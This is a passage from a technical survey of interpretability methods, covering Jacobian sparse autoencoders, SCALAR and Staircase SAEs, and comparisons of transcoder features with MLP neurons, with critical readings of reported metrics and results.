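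So far it is easier to tell when a transform is active than what it does. One was active on full stops and another on Spanish text, and overall these conditions were about as interpretable as transcoder features. To find out what the transforms do, the researchers first trained SAEs on the activations before and after the MOLT and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly, but the results were hard to interpret. They had more success with attribution graphs, where they labelled each edge between SAE features with the transforms that carry it. Some of these transforms performed recognisable operations. However, many edges ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is". In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which adds little to what was already clear from the two features.

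## Penalising dense connections between input and output features

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, leaving the MLP itself unchanged. The loss penalises the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features. Jacobian matching, by contrast, compares the derivatives of a replacement with those of the original layer.

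"Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders: Sparsify Computations, Not Just Activations" argues that readable features are not enough to make a computation readable. A Python function with 5 arguments can be understood, but one that actually uses 32,000 would be nearly impossible to reason about. Ordinary SAEs limit how many features are active on a token, but still allow every active input feature to affect every active output feature. Most earlier methods for finding a small circuit inside a model require researchers to choose a task first, while Jacobian SAEs look for sparse connections across all kinds of text.

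### The original MLP in new coordinates

The penalty applies to a function that turns input features into output features:

$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \tau_k$$

The steps run from right to left. $\tau_k$ keeps the $k$ largest input features, and the input SAE's decoder $d_x$ turns them into a vector. The original MLP, $f$, processes that vector, and the output SAE's encoder $e_y$ turns the result into output features. The full loss is

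$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

where $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the activations of the input and output features. Both are TopK SAEs, so the loss needs no penalty on the activations themselves. With $\lambda = 0$ it trains two ordinary, independent SAEs.

Farnik also described the method in a forum post, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. One reader asked whether the method simplifies the autoencoders' computation instead of the language model's, and why it would be better than pruning the model's weights. Pruning produces a different model, whereas this method keeps the model's weights frozen and changes only the features that describe the MLP's inputs and outputs.

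A small example shows how a new description can have fewer connections. Suppose that near some token the MLP maps $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 - x_2)$. If the input features are $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of them affects both outputs. If the input features are instead $a = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, each affects only one:

$$J_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{2} & 0 \\ 0 & \sqrt{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

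The sum of absolute values falls from 4 to about 2.83, although the function is the same. The sum of squares is 4 in both cases, so penalising it would not push training toward either description.

Unlike a transcoder, $f$ cannot produce the MLP's outputs by a different mechanism, because it is the MLP itself. Changing an input feature and running $f_s$ gives the real MLP's response to the decoded vector. Of the four levels of agreement, the one in doubt is therefore "same parts", meaning whether the model itself uses the features that the SAEs have found. If an output direction depends on twenty input features, the output SAE can also make the Jacobian sparser by not representing that direction, though this raises the MSE.

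Sparse connections on a single token would prove nothing, because every matrix is diagonal in the coordinates given by its singular vectors. The result is interesting only because the same features must work for all tokens, while the MLP's Jacobian changes from token to token. An earlier method, from *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), used singular vectors of the Jacobian between layers to look for such features. It recovered interpretable features in a network trained on modular addition and in a small image classifier. But on GPT-2 small and a 1-million-parameter language model, the interactions stayed relatively dense and the features were no easier to interpret than those of a standard baseline.

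A basis can have only as many directions as the activations have dimensions. Farnik and colleagues' SAEs have 32 or 64 times as many, which gives training far more freedom to find sparse connections. That freedom also makes sparse connections less surprising, so the method needs a control.

### From a trillion derivatives to 1,024 per token

Computing the whole Jacobian would be impossible in practice. With about 32,000 input features and as many output features, it has about a billion entries per token, or about a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens.

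Almost all of these entries can be zero. With $k = 32$, only 32 input features and 32 output features are active on a token, so only $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries matter. The definition of $f_s$ includes $\tau_k$ so that a small increase in a feature outside the top 32 has no effect. Without $\tau_k$, that increase would change the MLP's output, and the derivative would not be zero. Including $\tau_k$ does not change the output of $f_s$, because the input already has only $k$ active features.

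The remaining entries follow from the chain rule:

$$J_{\text{active}} = \big(W_y^{\text{enc}} W_2\big)\; \text{diag}\big(\phi'(z)\big)\; \big(W_1 W_x^{\text{dec}}\big)$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's weight matrices, $\phi'(z)$ contains the slopes of its neurons' nonlinearities on this token, and the encoder and decoder matrices include only the active features. Each entry is a sum over neurons. If an input feature raises a neuron's input by 0.5 per unit of activation, the neuron's slope is 0.8, and the weight from the neuron's output to the output feature is 0.3, the neuron adds $0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.12$ to the entry.

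This takes three matrix multiplications and a few steps that need less compute, whereas automatic differentiation would take $k$ backward passes. On Pythia 70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds around 9% to the training time.

Farnik and colleagues first trained the output SAE on $f(\hat{x})$, the MLP's response to the input SAE's reconstruction. This made training unstable because the output SAE's training data changed whenever the input SAE did, and was meaningless at the start. They then switched to $f(x)$, the MLP's response to the real activation. They also consider this more faithful, since both SAEs then learn from activations that occur in the unmodified model.

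### Fewer strong connections

The experiments used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Most results come from layer 15 of the largest, with 32 active features in each SAE and 300 million training tokens. Over 10 million tokens, Jacobian SAEs had far fewer large Jacobian entries than ordinary SAEs.

When $\lambda$ is low, the SAEs behave like ordinary ones, and when it is high, reconstruction and the model's predictions get worse. A range of intermediate values makes the Jacobian much sparser with only slightly worse predictions. Farnik and colleagues put the best value at about 0.5 for Pythia 410M and 1 for Pythia 70M. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1, results were generally poorer in the middle layers than in early and late ones, and they suspect that each layer needs its own setting.

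At high $\lambda$, nearly all the damage is to the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues don't explain why, but the formula for the Jacobian suggests a reason. The Jacobian depends on the input SAE only through its decoder vectors, which training keeps at length 1, but it depends on the output SAE through its encoder, which has no such constraint. Training can therefore lower every entry of the Jacobian at once by shrinking the output encoder's weights, which makes the output features too weak and worsens the reconstruction of $y$.

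The features were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs, judging by fuzzing scores on every layer of Pythia 70M and every second layer of Pythia 410M. But these scores rate each feature separately, so they don't measure whether the connections between features make sense, which is the method's goal.

Farnik and colleagues looked at the connections separately, by collecting text for the pairs of features with the largest average derivatives. In several of the pairs they show, the two features have nearly the same meaning. Both features are active on the first part of negative contractions (such as "didn" and "couldn") in one pair, on "non-" in another, on fragments of German names in a third, and on text about food in a fourth. These connections may well be real, since an MLP can strengthen something already present in the residual stream, but they reveal little about how the MLP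 computes anything new. A reader of the forum post pointed out that linking each output feature to the most similar input feature is already a good baseline.

A large derivative also does not mean that a connection contributes much. One of the strongest pairs has an input feature that is weakly active on the word "there" and strongly active on "may" or "would" after it. In the text that gave this pair its largest derivative, 0.33, the input feature's activation was at most 0.57 and the output feature's reached 4.7. If the relationship is linear, the input feature contributed no more than 0.19 of the 4.7, or 4%. An attribution graph would show a weak edge here because it multiplies the derivative by the activation, while the penalty uses the derivative alone. In a sample of 10,000 tokens on Pythia 70M, Farnik and colleagues found that derivatives correlated only weakly (around 0.1) with the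 activations of the features they connect.

### Sparser or merely smaller

TopK produces exact zeros in the activations, but nothing makes entries in the Jacobian of the active features exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues therefore count the entries above a small threshold, such as 0.01. This count can fall because the Jacobian is sparser or only because its entries are smaller. For example, if an output feature has four connections with derivatives of 0.5, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, all four are counted. Dividing them all by four gives 0.125, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.005, which reduces the count to one without changing their relative sizes.

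The crudest way to shrink the derivatives is to rescale the features. Doubling an input feature's activation and halving the length of its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but halves every derivative with respect to that feature. Keeping decoder vectors at length 1 prevents this. Training can still shrink the output encoder, so Farnik and colleagues checked whether that shrinkage explains their result.

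They compared different norms of the Jacobian. The $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, while higher norms depend increasingly on the largest entries, up to $L_\infty$, which is the largest absolute value. Uniform shrinkage would lower all the norms in proportion, as in the example above, where it takes $L_\infty$ from 0.5 to 0.125. On Pythia 70M, the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms fell clearly while the higher ones stayed roughly the same. The Jacobian became slightly smaller, but most of the change was a loss of weak connections while the strong ones remained.

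The penalty still depends on the scale of the model's own activations. Stretching the residual stream tenfold along one direction and adjusting the later layers to read it at a tenth of the strength would leave the model's predictions unchanged. But an output feature along that direction would then have activations and derivatives ten times as large, so the objective would penalise its connections most. A commenter on the forum post raised this objection, arguing that a measure of sparsity should not change if the computation stays the same. Farnik agreed with much of the criticism and left the choice of a better measure to future work.

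A related fault of the $L_1$ penalty is that it penalises a strong connection more than several weak ones that add up to less. Farnik and colleagues tried about a dozen alternatives. One of them, SCAD, levels off for large values, as the tanh penalty on activations does, and was slightly better, but they used $L_1$ in the paper because it is simpler.

### Trained and random networks

A method with tens of thousands of features to choose from might find sparse connections in any network, even one that has learned nothing. Researchers from the same group had just found a similar problem with ordinary SAEs.

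Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers that matched the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. In many settings, features from the random and trained models got similar fuzzing scores. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token in the text, so that even two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors. The scores then fell to about chance.

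The features of the random models were probably simpler, even though they scored well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low, so most features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to explain and test, and a random network can have one because it still gives each word its own recognisable vector. High interpretability scores are therefore not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

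Farnik and colleagues ran the same kind of control on connections, comparing trained Pythia models with copies whose weights had been re-initialised. Jacobians were sparser in the trained models, by a small margin with ordinary SAEs and a larger one with Jacobian SAEs. The penalty also reduced the number of strong connections by a larger proportion in the trained models. If the penalty worked only because SAEs are free to choose their features, it should have worked about as well on random weights.

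The two measures differ most clearly on Pythia 410M. On Pythia 70M, Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores were already noticeably lower for the random models than for the trained one, so the 70M results give less reason to prefer the Jacobian as a test.

The control's measurement is weak because it again counts entries above a fixed threshold. If training only made the MLP's responses smaller, the trained model would have fewer entries above 0.01 without being any sparser. The comparison of norms doesn't rule this out, since it compares two kinds of SAE on one trained model. Matching the size of the weights, as Heap and colleagues did, would not fully rule it out either, because an MLP's response also depends on how its weights line up with the features. For example, a neuron that reads $(1, 0)$ has a response of 1 to an input feature that writes $(1, 0)$ and 0 to one that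 writes $(0, 1)$, although all these vectors have length 1. Farnik agreed in reply to a reader that scale-free statistics would be useful for this comparison, and added that the comparison was not a central claim of the paper.

If the difference holds up, it shows that training gives an MLP a structure that lends itself to a sparse description, which interpretability scores alone cannot show. It does not identify one description as the model's own, because several sets of features might make the same MLP look sparse. In the forum post, Farnik presents the method partly as a test of whether sparse connections exist at all, believing that interpretability is almost certainly doomed without them. Farnik leaves open how to tell whether the graph of connections is the true one, and acknowledges that the penalty may hide some important causal links.

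### From small changes to large ones

Derivatives describe only small changes, so whether a sparse Jacobian implies a sparse mechanism depends on how close to linear each output feature is as a function of each input feature.

Farnik and colleagues tested this on layer 15 of Pythia 410M by lowering one input feature's activation by 1, a large change given the median activation of 2.5, and measuring the change in one output feature. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the size of the output change almost exactly matched the size calculated from the derivative. When they traced the whole curve for 10,000 pairs, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% had the shape of a JumpReLU, which is zero up to some point, then jumps and continues as a straight line, and the remaining 2% had neither shape.

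The jumps explain most of the failures. On Pythia 70M, 2.1% of pairs had a derivative near zero but a large change in the output feature. Typically the input feature's activation was just above the jump, and lowering it by 1 sent the output feature to zero. TopK can cause this. Suppose an output feature has an activation of 3, the cutoff for the top 32 is 2.95, and the derivative is 0.1. Lowering the input by 1 should reduce the output to 2.9, but that is below the cutoff, so the feature switches off and its activation falls by 3 instead of 0.1.

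The 97.7% average depends heavily on easy cases. A pair with no connection counts as a success because the derivative predicts no change and none occurs, and the penalty makes most pairs like this. The 2.1% of pairs where the derivative is near zero but the effect is large amount to about 22 of the 1,024 active pairs per token. Missing 22 connections could matter in a graph that is supposed to have few.

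The test also changes only one input feature at a time, so it can miss errors that appear when several inputs change together. For example, the product $ab$ is linear in each input separately. At $a = b = 1$ both derivatives are 1, and setting either input to 0 lowers the output by 1, as the Jacobian predicts. For setting both to 0, the Jacobian predicts a drop of 2, but the output falls by only 1. People who study circuits often switch off whole groups of features, so this case is not unusual.

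The Jacobian also omits connections involving inactive features. In the XOR network, if only the first pair of inputs differs, $g$ and $i$ are both inactive, so the Jacobian has no entry for the effect of $g$ on $i$, even though switching on $g$ would switch on $i$. The entry appears only on inputs where both features are active, so a single token's Jacobian describes only part of what the layer can do.

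Input and output features were linearly related more often with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones. Farnik and colleagues describe this as the SAEs inducing additional linearity in the MLP. The MLP itself has not changed, so the SAEs must have learned features between which it acts more linearly. This makes the Jacobian a better guide to how those features are connected, but the features may capture less of what the MLP computes. An MLP adds nonlinear combinations to a model that could otherwise compute much of its output with linear maps. If the SAEs represent the linear parts well and leave the nonlinear parts in their reconstruction error, the graph will look sparse because it omits the hardest part of the computation.

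### Cutting the weak connections

In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested Jacobian SAEs by removing connections instead of measuring derivatives. They ranked all connections between the two SAEs by estimated importance, kept only the strongest $n$, and ran the model. They cut each of the other connections by setting its input feature to zero when computing its output feature. They then measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, repeated this for values of $n$ from 1 to 262,144, and took the area under the resulting curve as the score. A low score means the predictions stay close to the original model's with few connections. This test switches features off completely, and many at once, so it covers cases the linearity test leaves out.

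Fillingham and colleagues used a tiny model trained on Shakespeare, with four layers and 216,000 parameters. Jacobian SAEs scored 24.5% better than ordinary TopK SAEs in layer 1 and 9.6% better in layer 2, but 14% worse in layer 3. In layer 0 they scored about seven times worse, although both scores were so low that the difference hardly matters. The researchers report an overall improvement of 8.54%, but the layer scores in their appendix add up to an improvement of only about 1%. They also used the same score to choose the best of twelve values of $\lambda$ for each layer, which favours the Jacobian SAEs.

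They suggest that they may have missed the right $\lambda$, or that some layers are less suited to the method. A second version of their score points to another part of the explanation. It measures the KL divergence from the model with both SAEs inserted and no connections cut, so it leaves out most of the effect of reconstruction error. The table gives both scores for layer 2, in units of 100,000:

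| $\lambda$ | Compared with the original model | Compared with the model with both SAEs inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAEs) | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| 0.0033 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 4.03 | 0.095 |

At the highest $\lambda$, the features interact so sparsely that the second score is 91% lower than for ordinary SAEs. But the first score is over two and a half times as high, because the SAEs no longer represent enough of the model to preserve its predictions. The middle setting gives a modest gain. Choosing $\lambda$ only by how sparse the connections are would favour the highest value, which gives the worst account of the model. (These values of $\lambda$ are not comparable with those of Farnik and colleagues, whose loss divides the penalty by $k^2$.)

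In layer 3, even the second score was worse with every value of $\lambda$ tested. The penalty lowers the derivatives between features, but in that layer it did not reduce the number of connections that the predictions depend on. This experiment is the most direct test so far of whether connections with small derivatives can be removed, though a four-layer model trained on Shakespeare may be a poor guide to larger ones.

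### Gated MLPs, attention and several layers

Farnik and colleagues' method works on one MLP at a time, and only on the plain kind that GPT-2 and Pythia use. Most recent language models have gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed versions of the input:

$$f(x) = W_2\big(\phi(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big)$$

They expect the extension to be easy, and the formula does need only one more term:

$$J_f = W_2\Big[\text{diag}\big(\phi'(W_g x) \odot W_u x\big)\,W_g + \text{diag}\big(\phi(W_g x)\big)\,W_u\Big]$$

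The encoder and decoder multiply the gated MLP's Jacobian on either side as before, but it is less clear that the Jacobian would remain a good guide to large changes. An input feature affects both factors, so their product is a curve even if each factor is a straight line. For example, if both factors are $1 + t$, the derivative of their product at $t = 0$ is 2, which predicts that lowering $t$ by 1 would reduce the product by 2. The product actually falls by only 1, from 1 to 0. A reader of the forum post asked about gated models for a related reason, citing evidence that transcoders work less well on them. No published results seem to settle the question, so the 97.7% figure can't be assumed to hold for models like Gemma or Llama.

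Covering a whole MLP block, with its normalisation step and its connection to the residual stream, is harder again. Fillingham and colleagues derived the Jacobian for this case:

$$J_{\text{block}} = W_y^{\text{enc}}\big(I + W_2\,\text{diag}(\phi'(z))\,W_1\,\text{diag}(h')\big)\,W_x^{\text{dec}}$$

The identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, and $h'$ contains the slopes of the normalisation. The formula requires a normalisation that treats each number separately. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of all the numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so each output depends on every input. Fillingham and colleagues considered its Jacobian too large to compute during training, so they fine-tuned their model to use a simpler function. This changes the model being explained, and it may not be necessary. Apart from a rescaling, the Jacobian of layer normalisation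 is the identity minus two matrices of rank one, so a program can multiply the 32 decoder vectors by it with little computation and without storing the full matrix.

Attention is a more serious obstacle because each output feature can depend on input features at every earlier position. The calculation therefore needs a block of 1,024 derivatives for each pair of positions, whereas an MLP needs one block per position. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, that is about 500 times as many derivatives.

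Fillingham and colleagues propose the Staircase SAE, which does not penalise connections and also works across attention. The SAE at each layer can use all the features of earlier layers, plus a set of new ones. This lets a feature that persists through the model stay a single feature. Separately trained SAEs might split it into several at one layer and merge them at the next, creating connections that are artefacts of training.

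Fillingham and colleagues' headline result is a 63% improvement over TopK SAEs across whole transformer blocks, but it uses a score divided by the number of possible connections. Staircase SAEs have many more features in later layers, and so many more possible connections: 20 times as many as the TopK SAEs at the last block. The undivided score there was 2.3 times as high, meaning worse, and dividing by 20 turns this into an 89% improvement. Across all four blocks, the undivided score was 29% worse. Fillingham and colleagues acknowledge that adding inactive features can artificially improve the divided score, and that the undivided score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. The undivided score is more relevant to someone reading the circuit, because they have to follow the connections that matter, however many others were possible.

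## Comparing trained transcoders with the original neurons and with known mechanisms

Researchers can check whether a dictionary contains parts of the original model, rather than relying on reconstruction error or KL divergence. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 released transcoders with the neurons of the MLPs they replace. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

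Neurons are a natural reference for transcoder features because an MLP's output is a sum of one vector per neuron. A feature that reads and writes the same directions as a neuron reproduces one of the MLP's components, regardless of the transcoder's reconstruction score.

### Features that copy a neuron

All these models have gated MLPs, where the activation of a single neuron is

$$a = \phi(g)\,u, \qquad g = w_g \cdot x, \quad u = w_u \cdot x$$

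When $g$ is large, $\phi(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is roughly $gu$ and responds most to changes along $u\,w_g + g\,w_u$. If $g$ and $u$ are about the same size, that direction is close to $w_u + w_g$ when $u$ is positive and to $w_u - w_g$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative ones, so the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B become 20,480 units.

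In this comparison, a transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its read and write directions each have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

A feature that writes in almost the same direction as a neuron doesn't necessarily fire when the neuron is active. Shabalin and Piotrowski took such features from Gemma 3 4B and measured how well the neuron's activation predicts when the feature fires. They used the AUC, the probability that the neuron is more active on a random token where the feature fires than on one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The median AUC was 0.998 when the cosine between the read directions was at least 0.85, but only about 0.61 when it was between 0.3 and 0.5.

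Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries but a large share of activations in late layers, because they fire over ten times as often as other features on average. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B, with a threshold of 0.6, they account for 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of activations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%. With a stricter threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model's layers, their share of activations ranges from 14% to 59% and exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders. The share is usually lower in early layers.

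These features also matter in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for every transcoder tested except one, where their share was about 38%. On Gemma 3 4B, their share stayed between 56% and 61% as Shabalin and Piotrowski cut the graph from 100 features per token to 10.

### Evidence from Jacobians, seeds and starting points

Each active feature adds one outer product to a transcoder's Jacobian, so the Jacobian of any group of features can be computed separately. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone had the same Jacobian alignment as the whole transcoder, about 0.3, and all the other features together had about 0.05.

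The high figure for neuron features partly follows from their definition. The cosine between two outer products equals the cosine between their read directions times the cosine between their write directions. A feature that passes both tests at 0.7 therefore has a cosine of at least 0.49 with its neuron's contribution to the Jacobian.

The low figure for the other features is more informative, because the measure does not favour copies of single neurons. Suppose four neurons are active, their read directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and so are their write directions. A feature that copies one neuron has a cosine of 0.5 with the MLP's Jacobian, and so does a feature that reads and writes equally along all four neurons' directions. The other features could therefore have scored well by faithfully combining several neurons. However, the measure covers only small changes to the input, and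 Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test larger ones.

They also trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer from different random seeds and counted the features that recur, meaning those with a close match in the other run for both directions. The table uses a threshold of 0.7 throughout.

| Transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
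|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 | 48% |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 | about 20% at most |

For TopK transcoders, making the dictionary much larger adds few features that recur across training runs. A dictionary of 1 million features contains about as many recurring features as the layer has signed neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the JumpReLU transcoder has tens of thousands of recurring features that don't match any neuron, and they don't explain these features.

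Comparing trained features with their random starting points shows the same split. In TopK runs, the read directions of features that don't match a neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their initial values. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training had left much of the random start in place. Features that did match a neuron had turned almost at right angles to their initial directions. In the JumpReLU run, most live features had turned a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

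Shabalin and Piotrowski present these results as three independent pieces of evidence that neuron features may be the only consistent part of the MLP that transcoders learn. However, the Jacobian results come from JumpReLU transcoders, while the results on seeds and starting points support the claim only for TopK, so no single type of transcoder shows all three patterns. The recurring JumpReLU features are clearly not products of random initialization, but they could still be products of the training data, since Olah's datapoint feature would probably recur across seeds too.

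### Better predictions from worse reconstructions

Although neurons appear to be a large part of what transcoders learn, keeping only the $k$ most active neurons in each MLP did worse than transcoders on both KL divergence and FVU until Shabalin and Piotrowski added their trained linear map.

With the map $W$, and leaving out an added constant, the replacement computes

$$\hat{y} = W \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\, d_i = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} a_i\,(W d_i)$$

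where $d_i$ is the direction that neuron $i$ writes to. The second form shows what the map changes. Every neuron stays active on the same tokens and with the same strength, but writes to a new direction. For Gemma 3 4B the map has about 6.6 million entries per layer, around 0.5% of the weights in a transcoder with 262,000 features.

The result on Gemma 3 4B, a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a higher FVU, held on every model tested.

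This comparison favours the neurons, because the map's training loss included the KL divergence and the transcoders' did not. Karvonen found that adding a small linear map after an SAE gives much of the benefit of fine-tuning on KL, so a transcoder with the same kind of map might match or outperform the neurons. The result is still good evidence that FVU is a poor guide to how well a replacement predicts, since the replacement with the larger reconstruction error predicted better.

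A second comparison is fairer because all the versions had the same training. Shabalin and Piotrowski added an affine bypass from the layer's input, and then an extra output vector for each active neuron. The bypass lowered the FVU below the transcoders' on the models they tested, and the extra vectors sometimes lowered it further. These additions would look like progress under an objective based only on reconstruction, but neither improved the KL divergence, so the replacement's predictions were no closer to the original's.

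#### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether circuits made of neurons can be as small as those made of SAE features. They used sentences such as "The athlete that the managers…", where Llama 3.1 8B must choose between "like" and "likes". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and set every other unit to its average activation. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely, and setting those neurons to their averages instead removed most of it. Circuits of SAE features needed a similar number of units.

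Two choices explain why earlier comparisons made neurons look worse. Some comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, although the neurons are the activations inside the MLP, after the nonlinearity. Using these activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. The other choice was how to estimate effects. The standard method averages gradients over several altered versions of the activations. Arora and colleagues instead replaced each nonlinearity with a linear approximation when computing gradients, which took one backward pass instead of ten and ranked the neurons better.

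They also criticise the comparison in *Circuit Tracing*, where Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron activation below some threshold to zero and found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than the neurons. Zeroing these activations damages the model before anyone traces a circuit. Without the threshold, a graph of neurons needs no error terms, because the neurons reproduce each MLP exactly.

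A circuit made of neurons also avoids the question of whether its parts exist in the original model, but it can be hard to read. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing method returned 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 that had clear descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For all but one group, changing the activations changed the model's answer. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their comparison on verbs used SAEs, not transcoders, and covered only a few sentence patterns.

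### What transcoders find that neurons lack

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared single neurons with single transcoder features on a standard set of 113 classification tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the best neuron detected a concept at least as well as the best transcoder feature in all eight models they compared. Transcoder features did better only on tasks about specific pairs of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger test from 1,500 common pairs such as "social security".

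Transcoders did better than neurons on this test, and the difference is larger than the scores suggest. Neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988, but a unit can have a high AUC without representing the pair. The text that activates the chosen unit most strongly is more revealing. For Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

The advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, a TopK transcoder passed the check for 2.6% of pairs. A Matryoshka version, which also has to reconstruct the output using only the first part of its dictionary, passed for 21.7%, although the two had similar AUCs. A dedicated feature for a word pair therefore does not prove that the MLP has a corresponding unit. The feature may exist because sparse training favors representing a common phrase with one feature.

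Another example suggests that some features combine neurons usefully. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-looking word pieces such as "red" and "ted". A TopK transcoder has a feature whose strongest activations are all on "red". Its write direction has a cosine of 0.73 with the closest single neuron and 0.85 with a combination of four. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that individual neurons mix.

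#### Removing features for addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested features by intervening in the original model. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write into a small subspace. They found 87 features in a released transcoder that write strongly into the same subspace. Of these, 63 each have a write direction that closely matches that of one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 match more loosely. The table shows how well the original model adds after they subtract the features' contributions from its MLP output.

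| Contribution removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 loosely matched features | no noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 features are artefacts of incomplete training. The table does not fully support this, because removing them along with the other 63 lowers accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. Subtracting twice the contribution of the 63 features lowers accuracy to 43.7%, so accuracy may depend mainly on how much is missing from the subspace in total. If so, some of the addition signal passes through features that look unimportant when tested alone. Braun and colleagues designed their adversarial tests to catch this kind of mistake.

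### Starting the features at the neurons

Because random starting points persist through TopK training, Shabalin and Piotrowski propose a simple change they call neuron initialisation. Before training, they set each feature's read direction to that of a randomly chosen signed neuron, add 10% noise and set the feature's write direction to zero. They then train as usual. With 262,000 features and 20,480 signed neurons, about 13 features on average start at each signed neuron, and the noise lets them drift apart.

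This adds no term to the loss and requires almost no extra compute. The transcoder reached the same loss sooner and had fewer dead features. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose read direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%.

That increase is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the features started at the neurons and TopK training tends to leave features near where they start. A feature can also read from a neuron's direction without performing the neuron's function. With a threshold of 0.6 on both the read and write directions, 69% of the features still did not count as neuron features. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many small MLPs, some features kept their initial read direction but never moved towards the neuron's write direction.

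The Jacobian is a better check because neuron initialisation doesn't set it directly. Transcoders initialised at the neurons had higher Jacobian alignment than ordinary ones.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried to enforce the match during training with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neuron}} = -\lambda \sum_j \big(c_j^{\text{enc}} + c_j^{\text{dec}}\big)$$

For feature $j$, $c_j^{\text{enc}}$ is the cosine between its read direction and a weighted combination of the read directions of its four closest neurons, and $c_j^{\text{dec}}$ is the same for the write directions. With neuron initialisation, adding the extra term raised the share of features that pass both tests at a threshold of 0.6 to 67%. The FVU was 0.018 higher than an ordinary transcoder's, and the KL divergence was also higher. The Jacobian alignment was better than an ordinary transcoder's but no better than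 with neuron initialisation alone. The extra term therefore produced many more neuron features but did not make the transcoder respond more like the MLP.

### Predicting the effects of interventions

A faithful replacement should predict the effect of changing an activation inside the original model. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues tested this in two ways for their cross-layer transcoders.

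They first checked the influence scores from attribution graphs, which add up all the paths from one feature to another. For pairs of features, they switched off the earlier one in the original model and measured the effect on the later one. The scores and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. A graph's influence scores are therefore a fairly good guide to which interactions are strongest. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the effects, so it doesn't show whether the scores predict their sizes.

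The other test compared how the original model and the local replacement model respond to the same change. Besides the cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, Ameisen and colleagues found a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The two figures fit together. If the original's response has length 1 and the replacement's has length $s$, a cosine of 0.8 gives an error of

$$1 + s^2 - 1.6\,s$$

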